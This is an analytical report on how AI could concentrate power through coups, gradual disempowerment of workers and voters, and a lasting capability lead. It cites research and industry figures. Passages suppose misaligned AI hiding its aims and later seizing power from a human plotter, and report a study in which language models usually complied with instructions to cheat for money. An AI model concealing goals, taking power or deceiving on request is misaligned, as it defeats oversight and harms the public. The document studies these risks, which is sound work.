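Some developers instruct their models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and to refuse even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers the company's mainstream, general-access models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Military and internal systems, which matter most for a coup, may therefore follow different rules.

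Contracts can also restrict what a government does with AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. OpenAI almost immediately announced its own agreement with the defence department, which it said contained similar limits. Like the resignation of one official, a refusal by one supplier draws attention to the demand but prevents little unless the replacement also refuses.

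Published rules are also weaker evidence than behaviour. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues instructed people and language models to cheat for money, for instance by misreporting a die roll. Most people refused to cheat outright, but the models usually complied. Explicit prohibitions made the models more honest, though not consistently. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a model might refuse an order to arrest legislators much more readily than an order to lie about dice. The study does show that a model's refusals have to come from training, because a model has no conscience and no career or family to worry about.

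*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to commit certain illegal acts, whoever orders them. This would address the most blatant coups, but coups often happen when people disagree about what the law is. Longview Philanthropy asks what a model should do with an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down later, or with a lawful order that would make later law-breaking easier. A system that strictly followed the law might have helped suspend civil liberties in Germany in 1933, because the president had signed the decree, and might have helped Orbán change Hungary's institutions, because he used valid constitutional amendments.

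Forethought also considers who should decide what an unclear law means, and finds a danger in each of three answers. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, the writers gain enormous power. If the systems defer completely to a court or committee, its members could stage a coup. Judges cannot do this today because soldiers would ignore an absurd ruling. If the systems interpret the text for themselves, a clever lawyer might find a loophole. Forethought's main recommendation is to test the rules and the models on as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

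### AI that a plotter cannot trust

A leader who used AI to stage a coup would be risking his life on the AI obeying him. Forethought accepts that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, meaning that it clearly pursues aims its developers did not intend. AI's unreliability could therefore deter coups for as long as it remained visible.

The deterrent has two weaknesses. First, human conspirators are unreliable too, and plotters have gone ahead even though about half of all coup attempts fail, so they would be deterred only if AI looked less trustworthy than the officers they could recruit instead. Second, a misaligned system might hide its aims. A plotter would then trust it, the coup might succeed, and the AI might later take power from him, which would be a disaster for him without protecting anyone else.

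Research that makes AI more dependable could weaken the deterrent while making an AI takeover less likely. One contributor to an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* warns that measures against coups can also raise or lower the risk of an AI takeover. Someone who thinks rule by a human usurper would be only a tenth as bad as rule by AI should check for such side effects before supporting a measure. Auditing AI systems for hidden aims would help against both coups and AI takeover.

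### Rival forces

Command of automated weapons can still be divided among several people. Rulers have long divided their armed forces to protect themselves. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where the ruler kept presidential guards or militarised police outside the regular army's command, although creating such a force could provoke the army into attempting a coup. Forethought recommends that democracies also divide control of military AI among several officials, obtain it from several independent developers, and give people a remote switch to turn it off.

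Rival forces can stop a coup only if they intervene. If developers trained military AI to stay out of any constitutional dispute, each system would be harmless alone, but together they would make up the inactive 90% of forces that Davidson describes. Training them to defend the constitution would avoid this, but they would then have to judge which side was defending it. Keeping enough human units able to intervene may be safer than either approach, if those units can act before an automated force has taken power.

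### One mechanism or several

The table lists the conditions that a coup with automated forces would need, along with the position in late 2026.

| Precondition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can replace soldiers and key officials | Plausible for some office work, but not for soldiers in general |
| A plotter can obtain enough automated force | Human operators still control most military systems |
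| The systems obey him when the law forbids it | Some developers' rules prohibit this, but rules for military models may differ |
| He trusts the systems enough to act | Doubtful with current AI |
| No rival force is able and willing to stop him | Not met in established democracies |
| He can govern afterwards without the public's cooperation | Not met anywhere |

Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually had to give up power because so much of society refused to cooperate. To avoid this, a ruler would need AI that could also run much of the economy and administration.

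Established democracies have extra protection against coups today. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, 22 of the 29 coup attempts between 2010 and about 2016 took place in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' development index. A student project described in LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup?* found that the military's influence in government was by far the strongest predictor of coups. Forethought argues that soldiers in stable democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be. If so, an army of machines would not automatically provide the same protection, though there is no historical evidence to confirm this because no such army has existed.

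This argument involves one mechanism, the removal of people who could refuse to cooperate, which could start in several ways. Any one of open loyalty, secret loyalty or exclusive access could start it, but all the preconditions in the table are required. Much more capable AI would make the first four preconditions more likely at the same time, so multiplying separate estimates of their probabilities would understate the risk.

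If every precondition held, replacing people could be enough to seize a country and to protect the new ruler from revolts by colleagues, soldiers or workers. That is more than any coup has achieved. The ruler would still face foreign states with armies and AI of their own. Forethought answers that very rapid progress might let the leading country dominate all the others, but this relies on a second mechanism, a lasting lead in AI, as well as on replacing people.

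## When governments no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers

A coup changes who controls a government. Most people could also lose their influence while the same government stayed in office, if it no longer needed anything from them. Tilly described how rulers who needed money and soldiers had to bargain with the people who supplied them. AI that did the work, earned the taxable profits and defended the country would leave those people with much less to offer. The argument that this would concentrate power runs as follows:

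1. Governments and business owners need most people's labour, taxes or military service.
2. People won political rights, and have kept them, partly because of this need.
3. AI could end the need.
4. Governments and firms would then lose their self-interested reason to serve most people.
5. Elections, laws and goodwill would not be strong enough to protect people without it.

### Two versions of the argument

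*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a source such as oil rather than from its citizens' work, so it gains little revenue by educating them. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. Technology companies, for example, gave engineers free meals and did their laundry because competitors wanted to hire them. Once AI is capable enough, Drago and Laine expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff, then lay off one layer of employees after another until only the senior executives remain. Governments would come to rely on taxing AI profits, and educating people for work would no longer earn back its cost.

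*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people influence economies, cultures and states both deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and without trying to, because none of these can function without human work. A government that ruined its workforce, for example, would ruin itself. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode this unintended influence, since a company or army that kept people in every decision would lose to one that did not. People's loss of influence in one area would then spread to others. For example, AI companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying governments and on making the public more comfortable with replacing people.

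Neither version requires anyone to plot a seizure of power. Drago and Laine's version requires powerful people to keep control of AI and follow their own interests. A finance minister who closes schools because they no longer raise revenue may not want to dominate anyone, but he is choosing to abandon people he could have helped. Kulveit and colleagues' version requires even less, because every decision could look reasonable to the person making it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

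The two versions can also end differently. Drago and Laine describe a few people or organisations holding nearly all the power, while Kulveit and colleagues think much of it might pass to AI systems that nobody directs.

People could lose power in this way while becoming richer. Suppose a country's output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the share paid to workers falls from 60% to 10%. Workers' income would rise from 60 to 100, but other people or machines would decide how to use the remaining 900. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until many of them cannot afford necessities.

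### Why an elite would share power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known formal account of why people's bargaining power led to democracy, most fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite governs a poorer majority. The majority could revolt and take everything, but the fighting would destroy part of the economy. People can organise a serious revolt only occasionally, perhaps during a recession or after a lost war. At those times the elite can offer them money, but the majority has little reason to trust the offer, because the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. Giving the majority the vote solves this problem, because they can then set taxes themselves, even in quiet years.

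For example, suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which the elite gets 60 and the majority gets 40. A revolt would permanently reduce annual output by 45, leaving the majority with 55 a year. The elite can be made to hand over at most 20 in any year.

| How the elite responds | Majority's average yearly income | Better than revolt (55)? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in years of unrest, which are 8 in 10 | 40 + 16 = 56 | Yes |
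| Pays in years of unrest, which are 2 in 10 | 40 + 4 = 44 | No |
| Gives the majority the vote | 40 + 20 = 60 | Yes |

An occasional threat is more likely to lead to democracy than a constant one, because a constant threat makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this as a reason why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance in the 1880s but had no fully democratic government until after the First World War. The elite can also use repression, which it will prefer if it costs less on average than the 20 a year it would lose by sharing power.

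Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries, which is some direct evidence that fear of revolt mattered. However, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that in Britain, much of the elite wanted a larger electorate so that politicians would spend money on public services instead of favours. If they are right, British voting rights depended less on the threat of revolt, so AI would endanger them less by removing that threat.

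### What AI would change in the model

In the model, the majority gains from revolt when the elite's share of income is larger than the share that revolt would destroy. In the example, the elite receives 60% and revolt would destroy 45%. AI could raise both shares. If the owners of AI received 95% of all income, the majority would be better off revolting even if revolt destroyed 90% of the economy. So a collapse in wages would, by itself, make revolt more attractive and give the elite a stronger reason to make concessions.

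The same is true if revolts can fail. Suppose defeated rebels lose everything and successful ones get 55. People who have 40 would need at least a 73% chance of winning for revolt to be worthwhile, while people who have 5 would need only 9%. The majority would lose its bargaining power only if AI made revolt almost hopeless. AI surveillance, automated police and automated soldiers might do that, and the soldiers could also carry out a coup.

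This suggests that the loss of workers' bargaining power is not enough to concentrate power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, repression would also have to be cheap and effective. Unemployment could come first, because AI can take over office work well before robots can police a city. For a time, most people would then be poor, angry and still dangerous to the government.

Citizens of established democracies already have the vote, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich try to overthrow a democracy when they expect to save more in taxes than a coup would cost them. Heavy taxes on AI profits to support the unemployed would give the owners of AI more to gain from a coup, and automation could make one cheaper.

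### Whether mass armies brought the vote

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies grew very large in the nineteenth century because railways could move and supply them, and shrank in the late twentieth century because precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with creating the mass army, had little effect on the share of people under arms. Technology therefore seems to have determined how many soldiers a powerful state wanted, as the argument about AI assumes.

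The study explains the size of armies, so it cannot show that the need for soldiers led states to extend the vote. The timing suggests a link in some countries. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, and its electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. But a state that needs soldiers can also force people to serve. Russia introduced conscription for men of all classes in 1874, three decades before it had an elected national parliament, and the Soviet Union had an enormous army without free elections.

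The end of mass armies is a better test of whether rights last after governments stop needing the people who hold them. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and many European countries did so after the Cold War, yet none of them took away the vote. Material benefits may not have lasted as well. Scheve and Stasavage found in separate work that countries which mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than others. The top rate of American federal income tax was 94% in 1944 and is 37% now, though wars are only one possible reason for the difference. Governments that stopped needing conscripts still needed workers and taxpayers, so they lost only one of their reasons to serve the public.

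### Oil and democracy

Oil states come closer to what Drago and Laine fear, because oil can replace most of a government's tax revenue. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income, religion and other differences. Ross estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on security forces, and their economies move fewer people into the modern jobs that help citizens organise.

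But Kuwait might have remained a monarchy without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, in some cases back to 1800, and with neighbouring countries that had few resources. They found no sign that oil or minerals made countries less democratic in the long run, and in some tests the effect on democracy was positive.

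Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most oil production in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry, just as prices rose steeply. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing the effect of oil to differ before and after this change. They found that oil did little harm in the earlier period but afterwards made dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

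The reply is fairly convincing, because there was good reason to expect a change in the 1970s. It also limits what we can infer about AI from oil. Oil protected rulers once the money went to the state, so a government whose AI companies paid little tax, or were based abroad, would not become a rentier state in the same way. The clearest effect of oil was to keep existing dictators in power. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already highly democratic did not.

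### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived great oil wealth. Drago and Laine report that oil supplies about 30% of the government's revenue and that the country's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, working courts, a critical press and little corruption. But most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show whether good institutions can survive when a government no longer needs its people to work.

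Oman and Equatorial Guinea had no such institutions. Each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat from the 1970s through 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that oil-rich autocrats share their wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion in the south.

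Oman's people received hospitals and schools but little say in how the country was run. A government that did not need its people might therefore keep them comfortable without giving them any power. Drago and Laine doubt that this comfort would last, because a ruler can return to repression, and AI could help him find and stop a revolt before it began.

### How far AI has replaced workers

Governments still depend heavily on workers. Kulveit and colleagues say labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers only nonfarm businesses, fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947. Most of that decline happened before companies began to use modern AI chatbots, so the record low is weak evidence about AI's effect.

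Evidence about young workers is more specific. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from a large payroll company to compare employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI. It found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, after allowing for changes affecting whole firms. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, nevertheless put the gap at 19%.

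Drago and Laine expected to see this pattern first, with companies hiring fewer beginners before they lay off experienced staff. But software firms had hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates may also have discouraged them from hiring. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations across the whole American labour market had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT.

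Businesses are also adopting AI more slowly than the technology is improving. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Tax revenue is another measure of a government's dependence on its people. According to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In Saudi Arabia, oil supplies about 75%. Drago and Laine would see a shift towards the Saudi pattern, with AI profits in place of oil, as a sign that the intelligence curse was beginning.

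### Why AI may favour larger firms

AI could also reduce the number of people who make economic decisions. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge was scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper, for example, knew what her customers wanted but could not easily explain it all to someone in a distant office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this obstacle because it can turn local know-how into data that a company can copy and move, and can process far more data than a human head office could.

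In their model, a head office and several local managers must decide who should own the shops. Managers work harder if they own their shops, while a head office that owns them all can coordinate them. Let λ (lambda) be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α (alpha) be the fraction of the uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. If the head office can handle K of N similar shops, central ownership is more productive whenever

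λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose the managers in a chain of ten shops could obtain a fifth of the value on their own. If the head office can handle only five shops, coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than 2.49 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets the head office handle all ten, the threshold falls to 1.24. Modest gains from coordination could then justify taking control away from the managers.

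Retailing moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% now. These national figures can exaggerate the loss of competition, since a chain that opens a branch in every town may give each town more choice. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local, for instance when milliseconds matter, when a situation is too rare for AI to learn from, or when the law requires a human decision.

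If the economy had fewer, larger firms, each would have more money for lobbying and fewer rivals to oppose it, but governments could still tax these firms or break them up, as the United States broke up Standard Oil. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the political danger depends mainly on whether those who hold economic power remain accountable. A single company or country would probably have to outgrow all the others to escape every such limit.

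### Jobs, votes, payments and shares

Past technologies destroyed many jobs and created others. Whether AI does the same depends on if some valuable tasks stay beyond its reach. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages at first rise as machines make the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. In the simulations where some tasks remain out of reach, wages fall sharply but later recover. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but argue that nobody would have a reason to fund the schools. However, parents with income besides wages, such as dividends or government payments, could pay the teachers themselves.

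People may also keep political power after they stop working. Pensioners don't hold jobs or serve in armies, yet the average OECD government spends about 8% of national output on their pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and no democracy has yet had an electorate in which hardly anyone worked.

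Governments could tax AI profits and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people even more dependent on a state that no longer needed them. On a small scale, Alaska already pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he was entitled to do so. Voters still had some influence, and the legislature approved a payment of $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high. Without a vote, recipients would have had to accept the governor's decision.

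Widely shared ownership of AI companies would give people a legal right to income that didn't depend on a yearly political decision. The poorer half of American households now own only about 1% of shares. Ownership also depends on courts willing to enforce it, and small shareholders rarely control a company. Shared ownership would protect people better than a government payment, but a ruler who no longer feared the courts or the public could take away either.

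Even a selfish ruler who expects to tax people for years has a reason to leave them enough to stay productive. The economist Mancur Olson called this an encompassing interest. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies the idea to a hypothetical AI far more capable than people and indifferent to their welfare. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and it cares little about the future. A ruler's encompassing interest would protect people only weakly if machines could produce much more than people with the same land and electricity, because even a patient ruler would then gain by giving those resources to the machines. Olson's ruler also remains an autocrat even if he treats his subjects well.

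### Whether people would act in time

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe societies sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause strikes, political movements or violent conflict long before the technology arrives. The criticism is serious because people have often resisted technologies that threatened their jobs, but it is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate, but think the AI companies' growing influence might defeat such efforts.

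The timing of resistance matters more than whether it happens at all. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded while the studios still needed them. If AI could have fully replaced the writers, a strike would have done the studios little harm.

Some kinds of bargaining power might outlast ordinary jobs. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and other people whose work trains AI should negotiate collectively with AI companies. A single writer has almost no bargaining power, because a company can easily find another text to copy. A large association could withhold new work until the company agreed to pay for it or to restrict how it used its models. Vincent and colleagues want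 governments to confirm that such associations would not break competition law. Their plan depends on AI companies needing new human writing and data, and that need may disappear if AI systems learn to produce good training material themselves.

Acemoglu and Robinson's point about promises also applies to sharing AI profits. OpenAI originally capped its investors' profits so that, if AI came to produce most of the world's wealth, any profits above the cap would go to humanity. In 2025 it restructured, removing the cap and leaving its non-profit foundation with about a quarter of the company instead. A promise to share future AI profits is worth more if people receive shares, votes or enforceable contracts now, while companies and governments still need their work.

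## A lasting lead in AI capability

A ruler who replaced his soldiers and officials with AI would still face foreign states with AI of their own. A large enough capability lead, meaning the gap between the best AI one actor can use and the best its rivals can use, might remove even that limit. Some researchers think such a lead could also concentrate power without a coup. Their argument is a chain:

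AI does AI research → the leader's AI improves faster → rivals fall further behind → the leader gains overwhelming wealth or force → nobody can limit the leader

Each step in this argument could be false. Companies and independent researchers have begun to measure the early steps, but support for the later ones comes from economic models and a few historical comparisons.

### Whether AI research can feed itself

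The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even better machine, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a process that starts earlier, when AI rivals human researchers. It estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking AI can do grows over 500 times faster. For example, if people supply 100 units of research effort, growing 4% a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing tenfold a year, AI almost catches up after two years and supplies about nine times as much as people after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth of this kind to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

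More effort does not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries tend to become harder as the easy ones run out. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback from AI would have to be to overcome this. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. In their model, AI progress speeds up by itself, without extra staff or chips, if:

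return on research effort × extra effort per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1

They set the first factor at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The last is about 6.5, the number of index points gained when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. For the product to reach 1, each index point would therefore have to add about 15% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it adds around 9%, which makes the product about 0.6. At that value, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 6%, then 3.6%, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero.

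The 9% is based on reports from Anthropic engineers that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the engineers very probably overestimated. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2–4% per point over the same range. However, the 9% is an average, and the recent return could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return over those points would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

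Bottlenecks could still weaken the feedback. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and by one estimate OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. Progress might also stall if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that each take half of the computing. If AI improved one stage until it needed almost no computing but could not improve the other, training would become only about twice as efficient. AI might also improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but much more slowly at strategy or running a factory. The leader would then have superb software but no overwhelming advantage in other areas.

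It may be hard to notice when the feedback in AI self-improvement becomes self-amplifying. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast without it. A record score is therefore weak evidence for or against self-amplifying feedback.

### What the developers report

Most of the evidence about AI doing AI research comes from companies that sell AI. OpenAI's November 2026 safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first externally released model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined that level as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. An unreleased model could have reached it earlier. The table adds four figures that Cunningham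 and colleagues collected from the companies.

| Measure | Latest figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain that staff attribute to Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
| Research decisions in which AI beat the human researcher | 64%, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic, April 2026 |
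| Share of research computing used for AI coding in-house | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Company's own rating for AI self-improvement | High | OpenAI, November 2026 |

All five are self-reported, and several are hard to interpret. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI has not published the share behind its 100-fold increase, which could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%. The companies also have reasons to exaggerate their progress, because investors reward it, and to understate it, because regulators may react to it.

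Independent tests are rarer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation. The result is useful evidence about research in general, but Epoch's staff do not train frontier models, so AI might do better or worse at the work that matters for the feedback loop.

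### Whether rivals are falling behind

So far, the lead in AI capability keeps changing hands. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, until February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times, and the median leading model held it for about seven weeks. If one company's AI were already accelerating its research decisively, that company should be pulling ahead of the others.

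The latest changes fit this pattern. On a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google took first place on 28 October 2026 with Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra moved into second place on 17 November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). On Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms and larger training runs together add about 16 to 18 points a year, so a five-point lead equals less than four months of progress.

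Rankings have three weaknesses as evidence against a runaway lead. They cover only released models, so a laboratory could be further ahead in private. The scores are uncertain, and some changes at the top may be noise. Epoch gives only a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A single score also mixes different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee scored GPT-6 Astra at 164 for software engineering and Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, although Astra was ahead overall. The lead in software probably matters more to a feedback loop in AI research than the lead in mathematics.

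Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a capability stays exclusive. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight models match the top closed models from six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to AI Central's *A week of new models*. DeepSeek had a commercial interest in reporting a small gap.

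The current lag is reassuring only if progress stays near its current speed, because faster progress would turn the same number of months into a larger gap in ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a rival seven months behind needs 1.9 times as much computing power to match the leader. If an intelligence explosion raised that yearly gain to 100-fold, a rival with the same lag would need almost 15 times as much.

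### Control of chips and computing

A company or country could also get ahead by controlling what AI runs on. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares market concentration across the layers of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Ten equal firms score 1,000, two score 5,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu compiled the figures in July 2026, though most of the market shares date from 2025.

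| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms together) | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | About 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | Not given |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |

One firm's 86% share of accelerators would alone give an index of about 7,400. The low figure for model use is less reliable because it comes from a single service, OpenRouter, which passes requests to different companies' models. The figure therefore leaves out people who go directly to a company's own app. Akimitsu's paper is also a single-author preprint, but the broad pattern of few chip suppliers and many model suppliers agrees with other accounts.

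ASML, the Dutch maker of the printing machines, has a monopoly on something others need and cannot replace, but this does not give it a capability lead because it does not develop frontier AI. Akimitsu argues that the danger in such layers is a cut-off in supply rather than a high price, since the price of a metal like gallium barely affects a chip's cost, but nobody can make the chip without its materials. A supplier could therefore decide who gets to compete, and so could a government that controls the supplier's exports.

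Governments are better placed than companies to turn these bottlenecks into a lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the American government took over the computing on its territory, it would control more than any company does. But China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. Each country can hurt the other, so both have a reason to find substitutes. DeepSeek, for example, trained V4 on chips from the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon.

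A stockpile of chips also loses value quickly. Epoch estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of all the capacity ever built is less than a year old. A leader would have to buy most of the new chips every year to stay ahead.

### Holding back the strongest models

Companies increasingly decide who may use their most capable systems. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before offering it to paying customers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two months later, it restricted another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser in tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

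The security case for such limits is strong. A model that can help a browser's developer find flaws can also help a criminal, so giving defenders access first lets them fix some flaws before criminals can use the model. Epoch showed the risk of having no head start by giving the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

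Limiting access to powerful models also lets a company choose which firms and governments get them, and leaves its own staff with the widest access. How much this adds to a capability lead depends on what the company withholds. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Approved customers can do more with it in those two fields, but a company using Fable 5.2 for engineering or planning is not a generation behind. A laboratory that kept a much better model to itself would be a greater concern, especially if its executives meant to use it in a coup.

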